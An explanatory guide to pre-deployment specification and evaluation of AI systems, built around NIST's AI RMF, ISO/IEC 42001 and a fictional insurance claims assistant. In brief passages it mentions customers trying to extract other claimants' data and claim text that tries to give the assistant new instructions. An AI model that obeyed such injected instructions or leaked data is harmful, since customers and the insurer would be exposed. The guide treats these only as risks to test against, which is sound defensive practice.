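# Specifications and capability evaluation suites for AI systems before deployment, and the evidence they should produce

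## The terms and the two frameworks in outline

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before people come to rely on it. The system's maker or buyer writes a specification, which sets out in testable terms what the system is for, where people may use it and what it must do. Evaluators then run an evaluation suite, a maintained set of tests that includes the tasks, the instructions for running them and the graders, which are the people or programs that decide whether an answer is correct. The organisation uses the results to decide whether the system meets the release criteria, the conditions that must all hold before it goes into use.

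These steps depend on one another. An accuracy of 95% may be ample for a system that suggests films and far too low for one that calculates drug doses, so a score means little to a decision-maker without a specification of what the score is for. The acceptance criterion links the specification to the score. It is the measured result, with its margin of uncertainty, at which a requirement counts as met. The decision also shapes the tests, because a high-stakes decision calls for more test cases and narrower margins than one the organisation can easily reverse.

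Testing also shapes the specification. The *Outline* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and standards, is a plan for a future standard on AI testing. It explains that evaluators cannot turn every requirement into a testable criterion. They can break user satisfaction, for example, into narrow metrics that a program checks automatically, or leave it abstract and judge it by other means. When evaluators cannot readily test a requirement, its authors have to rewrite it or say what other evidence they will accept. The authors also have to choose which conditions matter most, because each added component or situation multiplies the combinations to test, and time and money are limited.

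As an example, a fictional household insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims department. The assistant reads each incoming claim, sorts it by the kind of handling it needs and drafts a reply to the customer. A human handler checks the sorting and the draft, and only the handler can send the reply.

### Model and AI system

The insurer buys access to a model, meaning the trained network alone, instead of training its own. Its engineers then write instructions for the model, connect it to the policy database, limit what it may do, add safeguards and assign a handler to oversee its work. The result is an AI system, which consists of the model and its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and human oversight. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system more broadly, as any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs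 such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. A bare model could fall under that definition. The narrower sense is more useful for a release decision because the handlers will work only with the configured system.

Suppose the model's maker publishes an excellent score on questions about insurance policies, from a test that supplied the full and correct policy wording with each question. That score doesn't measure failures that arise from how the insurer uses the model. In the insurer's system a search tool picks the passages, and if it picks last year's wording, the model may reason faultlessly from the wrong text. An instruction to keep replies short may remove a condition that the customer needed to know about. A busy handler may approve a wrong sorting because the draft beside it is well written.

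A system can also perform better than the model it uses. A model that occasionally invents a settlement offer does less harm if a handler reviews every draft and removes the offer. Because the system may do better or worse than the model, an evaluator cannot infer the system's performance from the model's.

Engineers would normally deal with such a problem by testing each unit of the product separately and then testing how the units fit together. NIST gives several reasons why this often fails for AI. Models can behave unpredictably, which makes it hard to reason about their effect on the systems built on them. The parts of an AI system often influence one another in many directions, so they can't be separated into clean layers. A component that works well in one evaluation may also perform differently in deployment, where people and organisations interact with it in other ways.

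The developer also seldom knows how resellers and end users will use the model, while the end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The insurer can still use model results to shortlist models and spot weaknesses to probe, but these results cannot replace a test of the assistant as the claims department will run it.

### Verification and validation

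In NIST's outline, evaluation means determining whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria. Testing is one of many evaluation methods. It measures defined characteristics by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, such as counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset receive the expected response. User interviews are another method, and an evaluator may combine the two.

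Verification is an evaluation that checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation is one that checks whether it serves its intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, and adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own needs. A supplier with a good specification can therefore verify a product on its own premises but can hardly validate it without the customer.

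A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the insurer's specification requires the assistant to send every claim that mentions an injury to a senior handler, and the assistant does so throughout the tests. Verification has succeeded for that requirement. If the handlers then spend longer correcting drafts than they used to spend writing letters, validation has failed, and the fault lies in the specification, which omits handling time. More testing against the same specification would not have exposed this fault.

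NIST calls all these activities TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's definitions are still provisional. It invited comments on the outline until September 2025 and plans to pass a fuller draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation, after which it will no longer control the wording.

### Capability and tendency

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it properly, while a tendency is what it does in ordinary use. For example, a capability test would check whether the assistant can tell storm damage from slow wear, given a clear description and good instructions. A test of tendency would measure how often it promises payment before a handler has checked the cover.

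Evaluators must test for capabilities and tendencies differently. To find a capability, they try to bring it out with better instructions, more suitable tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. A genuine success shows that the capability exists, but a failure shows much less because a better set-up might have succeeded. To estimate a tendency, evaluators leave the system in its normal configuration, give it a representative sample of ordinary inputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. Heavy prompting would distort the estimate because users don't prompt the system that way in daily work.

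Confusing what a system can do with what it usually does leads to mistakes in both directions. The insurer needs the assistant to sort claims correctly day after day, and success under ideal conditions doesn't show how it will handle a rambling letter about three separate leaks. Conversely, an assistant that never promised payment across a sample of routine claims may still do so when a customer writes insistently enough, so a low rate of unwanted behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence that the system is unable to misbehave. Evaluations seldom settle either question with certainty. NIST warns that AI evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings, and that some characteristics of systems based on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty.

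### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Two documents give organisations a structure for this work. The older is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to it over 18 months. NIST intends the framework for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector. It has no legal force of its own, although a contract or statute can refer to it.

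The working part of the framework is its Core, which NIST divides into four functions:

- GOVERN covers the policies, responsibilities and culture through which an organisation handles AI risk, and it runs through the other three.
- MAP establishes the context: the system's purposes, users, setting and requirements, the harm it could do, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- MEASURE analyses, tests and monitors the risks that MAP has brought to light.
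- MANAGE covers what the organisation does about those risks in the light of the measurements.

Specification, tests and decision fit this scheme fairly well. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the outcomes of MAP are the basis for MEASURE and MANAGE, and measurement provides a traceable basis for management decisions, from recalibrating a system to withdrawing it. Most of what belongs in a specification therefore comes from MAP, the evaluation suite belongs to MEASURE, and the release decision draws on MANAGE. One exception is that NIST puts an initial go/no-go decision at the end of MAP, before most of the testing, so the insurer could abandon its assistant based on the context alone. NIST expects most users to set up GOVERN, begin with MAP and then move back and forth among the functions, which it does not intend as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

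Each function is divided into numbered categories and subcategories. MEASURE has four categories. In MEASURE 1, an organisation chooses and applies its methods and metrics, and records the risks that it will not or cannot measure. In MEASURE 2, it evaluates the system for what NIST calls trustworthy characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. This category has thirteen subcategories and includes most pre-deployment testing. MEASURE 3 covers tracking known risks over time, and MEASURE 4 covers gathering feedback on how well the measurement works. NIST wants organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly while they are in operation.

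In August 2026 the home page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being updated". Some third-party websites announce a version 2.0, but NIST's notice gave no number or date for the new version. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. One category, GOVERN 3, is about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so at least some of the numbered items are likely to change. An organisation that cites an item by number would do well to cite the version too.

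An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST therefore now writes "SI" where it used to write "AI", in drafts such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the new term for now covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI.

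### ISO/IEC 42001

The other document is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly issue worldwide technical standards. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a standard for a management system, meaning the connected policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. It shares its clause structure with the ISO standards for quality and information security. It therefore applies to the insurer, and to the claims assistant only as one of the things the insurer manages.

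NIST phrases its framework as outcomes to work towards. ISO and IEC write theirs as requirements, using the word "shall", so that an auditor can check whether an organisation meets them and a certification body can issue a certificate. Top management has to establish an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation has to assess and treat its AI risks, examine how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It also has to determine its role for each system, because the role affects which requirements apply and to what extent. The insurer is a customer of the model's supplier, and also the developer and operator of the assistant that its engineers build around the model.

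Annex A of the standard is a catalogue of controls. A control, in the definition that ISO/IEC use, is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and a note to the definition concedes that controls may not always have the intended effect. Annex B gives guidance on putting them into practice. The part of the catalogue that bears most directly on specification and testing is A.6.2, on the life cycle of an AI system. Its controls cover these tasks:

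- A.6.2.2: specifying what the system must do
- A.6.2.3: recording how the organisation designed and developed it
- A.6.2.4: verifying and validating it
- A.6.2.5: planning its deployment
- A.6.2.6: running and monitoring it
- A.6.2.7: writing technical documents for the people who need them
- A.6.2.8: keeping event logs

An organisation need not adopt every control in the annex, but it must draw up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It may also add its own controls. A firm that uses a finished product exactly as delivered might exclude A.6.2.3 because it designs and develops nothing. The insurer could hardly argue the same, because it wrote the instructions and connected the tools itself. Two organisations can therefore both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while applying different controls, and readers can see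 the difference only in their statements of applicability.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on 13 March 2026 without changing the text. The national standards bodies of CEN's member countries had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. For companies, the standard remains voluntary, as ISO standards generally are, unless a law or contract makes it binding.

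Neither document contains a pass mark. NIST leaves each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance, and ISO/IEC require it to establish its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. An organisation with lax criteria could follow either document closely and still release a weak system. The insurer has to decide for itself how many wrongly sorted claims it can accept, and of what kind, and write those limits into its specification.

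## What a written specification should contain

The people who build, test and approve the claims assistant need one document that states what they are judging it against. It should cover the assistant's purpose and users, operating conditions, excluded uses, exact configuration, requirements with their acceptance criteria, and known limits, as well as the procedure for handling failures and the changes that require the document to be reviewed.

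Four sources can help in writing the specification, though none is a complete template. Control A.6.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, a single sentence, requires an organisation to specify and document its requirements for new AI systems and for material enhancements to existing ones. Annex B of the standard gives guidance on the control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full standard unchanged. NIST's framework covers the same subject in two items. MAP 1.1 covers purpose, users, setting, applicable law and assumptions, and MAP 1.6 covers the system requirements, which an organisation should draw from the people concerned. NIST's *Map*, part of an online companion to the framework, suggests actions for both.

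The other two sources are about documentation more generally. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) drafts a standard for NIST on what developers publish about their models and datasets. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation set out in the European Union's AI Act. This documentation is legally required only for high-risk systems, as the Commission's *Article 11* page explains. The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. The insurer can still use Annex IV as a checklist.

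### Purpose, users and operating conditions

The insurer's statement of purpose can be short: the assistant sorts household-insurance claims by the handling they need and drafts replies for a human handler. The specification should name both the users, who are trained claims handlers, and the customers, who never operate the assistant but are affected by its mistakes. Testers need this information to choose realistic cases and suitable judges. A draft that a trained handler can correct in ten seconds might badly mislead a customer who received it directly.

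The guidance on A.6.2.2 adds the organisation's reason for wanting the system, such as a business case, a customer's request or a government policy. NIST also suggests looking for alternatives without AI. The insurer might find that a web form asking "Is water still coming in?" picks out many urgent claims at almost no cost. If it builds the assistant anyway, it should record its reasons, because whoever reviews the project in two years will need them to judge whether it still makes sense.

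Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the requirements must hold. For the assistant they include the languages customers write in, the channels (email, web form, scanned letter), the length of a typical claim and the daily volume. Far more claims arrive the night after a storm, and in a different mix, so a score from a quiet month may not apply. ISO/IEC's guidance recommends setting an acceptable range for each such factor. It also lets an organisation name factors that excuse poor performance, such as low image resolution, provided it documents how it will handle them. The insurer could send every scan below a certain legibility straight to a handler and leave those scans out of the accuracy figures.

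### Excluded uses

The insurer should write down that it does not want the assistant to decide whether to pay a claim, estimate a settlement, look for fraud or handle motor policies, because people may use it for these tasks anyway. NIST tells organisations to expect people to repurpose widely deployed AI tools whatever their makers intended, and borrows the medical term "off-label" for such uses. Suppose a team leader notices that the assistant's summaries make exaggerated claims easy to spot and starts using them to refer customers to the fraud department. No one has tested the assistant for detecting fraud, and its good record at sorting claims is no evidence that it can.

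A written exclusion works better when other measures support it. The insurer can withhold access to the payments system, which makes one excluded use impossible, and can train team leaders on the others. Amironesei and Dunietz note that stating an out-of-scope use can itself reduce the risk that someone will use the system that way by accident, but their draft leaves the field for such uses optional.

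### The exact configuration

Since a test result belongs to the system that produced it, the specification has to identify that system closely enough for someone else to rebuild it. For the assistant this means:

- the model's name and dated version, and settings such as the maximum length of an answer
- the full text of the instructions
- the tools, here the search tool and the policy database, with their versions
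- the permissions: the assistant may read policies and claims, may write drafts and may not send anything
- the safeguards, such as a filter that looks for other customers' policy numbers in a draft
- the handler's part in the process, including what the handler sees on the screen

Annex IV is the most thorough of the four sources on this item. It covers the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, how the components feed into one another, and any pre-trained systems or third-party tools the provider has used or modified. Amironesei and Dunietz cover only the model, which they define as its architecture and parameters. They leave out even the filters that developers commonly ship with a model, because they found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others, and they judge the practice of documenting whole systems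 to be less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. For now, the insurer has to write the system-level part of the specification without a NIST template.

### From a wish to a requirement

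NIST's example of a system requirement, in MAP 1.6, is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". Nobody could test that requirement as written. To make it testable, the insurer has to decide what event counts as a failure, what unit to count failures in, which cases to test, who judges them, and how many failures it will tolerate.

The event is the disclosure of another claimant's name, address, policy number or claim details. The unit is the whole conversation about one claim, because a leak harms the other claimant as much in a long exchange as in a short one. The insurer counts a disclosure as soon as it appears in a draft, because a count of sent letters would also depend on how many disclosures the handlers caught. The cases are ordinary incoming claims. The insurer separately tests customers' deliberate attempts to extract data, since the rate from ordinary claims would reveal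 little about them. It sets a limit of one conversation with a disclosure in every 1,000.

Writing the limit down forces the managers to consider what they are accepting. In a year with 20,000 conversations, it would allow about 20 disclosures in drafts, which the handlers would have to catch. Meeting the limit doesn't make any of these disclosures lawful. A manager who finds 20 too many should say so before anyone has paid for the tests.

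The insurer treats two other wishes in the same way, and the specification ends up with three numbered requirements:

- **R1.** The assistant marks at least 95% of urgent claims as urgent, and the test shows this with 95% confidence.
- **R2.** The assistant discloses another claimant's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000.
- **R3.** The assistant passes claims outside household cover to a person.

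R1 began as "urgent claims should get prompt attention". It needs to define urgency, for example as an unsafe home or damage that is still spreading. It also needs a way to settle hard cases, so two experienced handlers label each test claim independently and a third decides where they disagree. R1 requires 95% confidence because a slightly worse system could reach 95% on a small sample by luck.

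The percentage in R1 refers only to urgent claims. If 50 claims in 1,000 were urgent, an assistant that never marked anything urgent would score 95% on overall accuracy while missing all 50. However, an assistant that marked every claim urgent would pass R1. The insurer should therefore also record how many ordinary claims the assistant marks urgent, and set a limit if the urgent queue grows too long to be useful.

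ISO/IEC's guidance mentions the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error. It is calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of claims marked urgent that really are urgent and R is the share of urgent claims that the assistant finds. The formula treats the two errors alike, so an assistant that finds 90% of urgent claims and raises no false alarms scores 0.947, the same as one that finds all of them but has 10% false alarms. The second assistant is clearly better for the insurer, since a false alarm takes up a minute of a handler's time and a missed emergency can leave a family without a kitchen. The guidance offers F1 only as an example, to be chosen after weighing the two kinds of error, and here the difference between them is a reason not to use it.

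R3 contains no percentage, so a single misrouted claim breaks it, and no number of correctly routed claims can prove that the assistant will never break it. The insurer can accept R3 when a fixed set of test claims produces no failure, but should record that this does not rule out failures on other claims. Part of R3 may not need the model. Ordinary software can look up the policy number and divert every claim on a motor or travel policy, and an engineer can check that rule by reading the code. The assistant then only has to recognise the harder cases, such as a customer with a household policy who writes about a dented car.

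The 95% target needs a basis, and ISO/IEC's guidance points to the advice of domain experts, the expectations of the people affected and the performance of the existing process without AI. If the clerks who now sort the post catch 97% of urgent claims, a 95% target would allow worse performance, and the insurer would need a reason to accept that. NIST adds, under MAP 1.5, that an organisation should set the maximum risk above which it will not deploy the system, and keep the decision independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest in the outcome.

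MAP 1.6 is mostly about whom to ask for requirements. NIST recommends interviewing end users, doing user research and involving groups that the system may affect. It warns that without complete written requirements, teams tend to overlook business and customer needs, fall back on groupthink and attend only to computational requirements. The insurer's engineers might never have thought of R3, but a handler who has spent years forwarding misdirected motor claims would probably raise it in the first interview.

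### The specification and the prompt

An assistant's instructions, its prompt, may leave out requirements that belong in the specification. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to requirements that a prompt omits. They gathered 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They drew these from existing prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Then they wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for a task, and used programs and model graders to check the answers against all 20. The model graders agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time on average.

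Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. An insurer's requirements are mostly conditional. An assistant will probably write a polite, well-organized letter without being told to, but it is much less likely to mention temporary accommodation whenever a home is uninhabitable.

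Yang and colleagues found that models follow requirements less reliably when the prompt includes all of them. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated them one at a time. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and to 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but many of those the models met less often had no obvious conflict with the rest. An automatic search that dropped requirements the models already met by default made the prompts more than 40% shorter and raised average performance by 3.8%.

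These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably cope better with long instructions, so the percentages will have changed. The study also used invented prompts and involved no working development team. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. The specification should contain every requirement, the prompt should contain those that testing shows the model needs, and the evaluation suite should test every requirement, because someone reading the prompt cannot tell which omitted requirements the model will meet anyway.

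### Known limits, failure and hand-over

A known limit is a weakness within the intended use, whereas an excluded use lies outside it. The assistant may sort claims in Polish less reliably than claims in English, or miss damage that appears only in a photograph. Handlers who know this can read those claims more carefully. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the system is intended to be used, as well as an overall figure, so readers can see which customers the assistant serves badly even if its average is good. The first draft of this part will be mostly guesses. NIST expects designers to define a system's knowledge limits in advance, then confirm and refine them through testing.

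The specification also has to define what happens when the assistant fails. The search tool may be down, the model may return nothing, or a claim may arrive in an untested language. In each case, the safe course is to place the claim in a handler's queue without a category or draft, and with a note of the reason. A guess would be worse because the handler could not tell that a confident draft was written without access to the policy wording.

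Handing a claim to a person is safe only if that person is there and has time. The specification should therefore set out who receives such claims, how soon that person must look at them and how many the department can handle. On the night of a storm, the assistant might hand over several hundred claims, including the most urgent. Annex IV requires an assessment of the necessary human oversight measures, including technical means that help people interpret the output. For larger failures, ISO/IEC's guidance, in its part on technical documentation, recommends a plan that may include going back to an earlier version, switching off individual features and notifying users. The insurer's plan might simply be to return to manual sorting, as long as enough staff still know how to do it.

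### Changes that reopen the specification

Under the guidance on A.6.2.2, an organisation should revisit the requirements when the system cannot operate as intended or when new information could improve them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), a companion standard, treats such revision as normal. Developers often work in cycles of specifying, demonstrating a prototype and refining, and the requirements continue to change during use as unforeseen situations arise.

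The insurer can list the changes that should lead someone to reread the specification and decide which tests to repeat: a new model version, a change to the instructions, an added tool or permission, a new group of users, a new type of policy and a change in the law. The model version belongs on the list even when the supplier describes the update as minor. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim, and a developer who relied on skimmable text would have had no warning.

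Annex IV allows for changes that the provider plans in advance, with a description of how the system will continue to comply. For a routine change, such as the insurer revising its policy wordings every January, the specification can name the tests to repeat each time, so nobody has to revise the whole document.

Changing an acceptance criterion requires more care than changing the system. Suppose the assistant finds only 92% of urgent claims and someone proposes lowering R1 to 90%. ISO/IEC's guidance permits this in principle. Under it, an organisation whose system misses its criteria should reconsider the intended use or the performance requirements, or manage the deficiencies in some other way. The lower figure may be reasonable if handlers also read every claim within the hour. But a criterion changed after the results are in no longer tests anything. The insurer should keep the old figure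 in the record, with the date of the change, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it. That person should not be responsible for meeting the project's deadline.

### Where the four sources differ

The following table shows where each of the eight matters appears. The entries for ISO/IEC 42001 include the guidance in Annex B, which an organisation may adapt without having to justify the changes.

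| Matter | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's MAP function | NIST's draft on model documentation | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Rationale and goals; intended use in the impact assessment | MAP 1.1 | Optional; recommended in the default profile | Intended purpose |
| Operating conditions | Acceptable range for each factor | MAP 1.1 | Domains of use, optional | Hardware, connected systems, input data |
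| Excluded uses | Foreseeable misuse, in the impact assessment | MAP 1.5 and 2.2 | Optional | No separate entry |
| Configuration | Design and architecture | Dependencies on other systems, MAP 2.2 | The model alone | Versions, components, third-party tools |
| Requirements and criteria | Required; the organisation sets the figures | MAP 1.5 and 1.6 | Test results, without pass marks | Metrics and expected accuracy, without pass marks |
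| Known limits | Technical limitations | MAP 2.2 | Recommended in some cases | Limits, with accuracy for specific groups |
| Failure and hand-over | Failure plan | Oversight roles, MAP 1.1 | Handling of incidents, optional | Human oversight measures |
| Changes | Revisit the requirements | Recheck assumptions, MAP 2.3 | Update policy, optional | Planned changes and a record of past ones |

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework organise this material differently. In a table that matches its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST pairs MAP 1.6, on system requirements, with the guidance on A.6.2.2, and MAP 1.1, on intended use and users, with the clauses on impact assessment. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore keep its requirements in one document and its account of users, intended use and foreseeable misuse in another. If engineers write the first and the compliance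 department writes the second, the two can become inconsistent, and the testers may see only one of them. The insurer would do better to put both in the specification and refer to it from the impact assessment.

Unlike the rest, the NIST draft is for public documents, which have to leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. An internal specification can include them. A document that only identifies the model can conform to the draft's basic template. The default profile, a more detailed version for general use, recommends but does not require a statement of intended use and an account of the evaluation. Amironesei and Dunietz keep the basic template loose so that it fits every kind of model, and they expect stricter profiles for particular fields. This is a first draft, and NIST took comments on it until September 2026.

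Developers leave optional fields empty. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A blank section doesn't prove that nobody ran any tests, and many models on the platform are hobby projects. But buyers most need to know about limitations and evaluation, so they should ask for this information in the contract.

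### Behaviour specifications

Some AI companies publish another kind of specification, which describes how a model should act across all its uses. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, cover what a model should refuse, whose instructions take priority and how it should treat contested topics. The companies use these documents to train models and to inform the public. The documents consist largely of principles that call for judgement, such as the Model Spec's "assume best intentions", and seldom set pass marks. A tester who found that a model departed from a principle in 3% of conversations could not tell from the document whether that rate was acceptable.

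The principles can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One such request asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that a move to cloud computing will certainly halve its costs. After filtering, they gave more than 300,000 distinct scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and they used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

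Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, by majority vote of three judge models from different companies. They were most interested in scenarios where all five failed, since a rule that no model follows may itself be flawed. All five failed in 0.7% of scenarios where their responses largely agreed and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some of these cases, the researchers found that helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. They also found gaps in the Model Spec. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models declined, but some suggested lawful ways to stay safe and others only refused. The judges passed every answer because the Model Spec gave them no basis for preferring one to another.

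The judges' disagreements may be the most useful result for anyone writing a specification. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In one case, a model explained loan underwriting with a simplified example, and one judge accepted the answer as educational while another objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the text and few to outright mistakes.

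None of these percentages describes everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict. Models also did the judging, and five models from one company might share a fault unrelated to the wording of the rules. The insurer could still usefully borrow the method by giving several handlers the same 50 drafts and the text of a requirement, then comparing their verdicts. Wherever they disagree, the requirement probably needs a definition or an example. Without one, whoever applies the requirement decides what it means. *Mind the Gap (2026)* makes this point about training: when principles conflict or leave gaps, the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to make the choice, which gives them a good deal of discretion.

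The insurer can use its supplier's behaviour specification as background, for instance to learn how the model should respond when a customer's letter contradicts the insurer's instructions. The insurer still needs R1 to R3, because the supplier doesn't know what the insurer means by an urgent claim.

### Can anyone specify a general-purpose model?

People use language models for tasks that nobody listed in advance, and no document could state the right behaviour for all of them. A sceptic could therefore object that a written specification suits a lift or a payroll program better than a language model. ISO/IEC accept much of this in their life-cycle standard, which contrasts AI systems with traditional applications built on fixed, well-defined requirements. The standard describes the behaviour of machine-learning models as emergent, meaning that nobody programs it explicitly, and warns that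 formal testing of their correctness has inherent limits. The findings of Zhang and colleagues also support the objection, since a search revealed conflicts even in a long and careful document.

The objection holds for the model itself, but the insurer is specifying one use of a model, with one group of users, a few permissions and a person who reads every draft. NIST observes that a task's benefits and risks are easier to map when the task is defined clearly and narrowly. The EU's AI Act also treats models and finished systems separately. According to the *Annex XI* page from Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, providers of general-purpose models must describe the tasks they intend the model to perform, the kinds of AI system it can become part of and their acceptable use policies. Annex IV covers a finished system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy for that purpose and the oversight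 it needs.

Even in a narrow use, customers can write anything in a claim, including text that tries to give the assistant new instructions, and the model retains abilities that the insurer never asked for. NIST recommends checking for capabilities beyond the planned ones and revisiting earlier risk decisions when any turn up. The reply is therefore stronger the more tightly the configuration limits what the system can do. It succeeds for the claims assistant, which can only read, sort and draft, but is much weaker for an agent that can browse the web, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf, because the list of things such a system must not do has no obvious end.

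## How a capability evaluation suite is built

Once the insurer's requirements are testable, whoever builds the tests states the decision the results will inform, chooses the cases, grader and running conditions, and then reads the assistant's answers one by one. A mistake at any step can produce a precise score that measures the wrong thing.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a draft guide for evaluators, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, and the draft covers benchmarks that a program or a model can grade. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and adds advice for outside evaluators, who test systems that other organisations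 made. The Network is a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

The Network's guidance doesn't cover how to build a test from scratch, how to test agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with tools) or how to interpret results. The insurer most needs help with building a test, because public benchmarks are unlikely to use its definition of an urgent claim. For this, two studies of faulty benchmarks are at least as useful as the guidance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) inspected ten popular benchmarks for agents.

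### The decision and the construct

The Network tells evaluators to begin with the reason for the evaluation, because it affects every later choice. The insurer must decide which model to buy and whether to release the finished assistant, and it needs a different test for each decision. Only the ranking matters when choosing a model, so the cases should be hard enough to separate the candidates. R1 sets an absolute level for release, so that test needs the same mix of cases that the claims department receives. A test full of difficult cases might rank the models well but badly understate the share of urgent claims that the assistant would find in normal use.

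The next step is to define the construct, which is the ability or property the test is meant to measure. The Network asks evaluators to define it precisely enough to act on, state what it excludes, and measure any component skills separately. For R1, the construct might be recognising an urgent claim from what the customer sends. This involves reading the letter, picking out the relevant facts and applying the insurer's definition. If the assistant misses urgent claims mainly in scanned letters, the cause may be poor text recognition, which new instructions to the model won't fix. Evaluators can see this pattern only if they record results for each channel separately.

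A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support conclusions about the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Experts can check whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the construct. Evaluators can check whether scores predict later performance in the real setting. They can also compare scores across tests, because a valid test should correlate with tests of similar abilities and much less with tests of different ones. If models' scores on the urgency test rose and fell with their scores on a spelling test, the urgency test would probably be measuring tolerance of bad spelling. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this last check to 56 benchmarks.

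### Choosing or writing the tasks

Evaluators who want to use an existing benchmark should first survey what is available. The Network advises them to write down what each benchmark claims to measure, read some of its items, and decide whether it measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts the outcome of interest. They should also check whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score too close to the top to tell apart, and whether its questions may have appeared in the models' training data. For the insurer, a public test of insurance knowledge would be a related measure. It could help with the shortlist, but someone would have to show that models that score higher on it also sort claims better.

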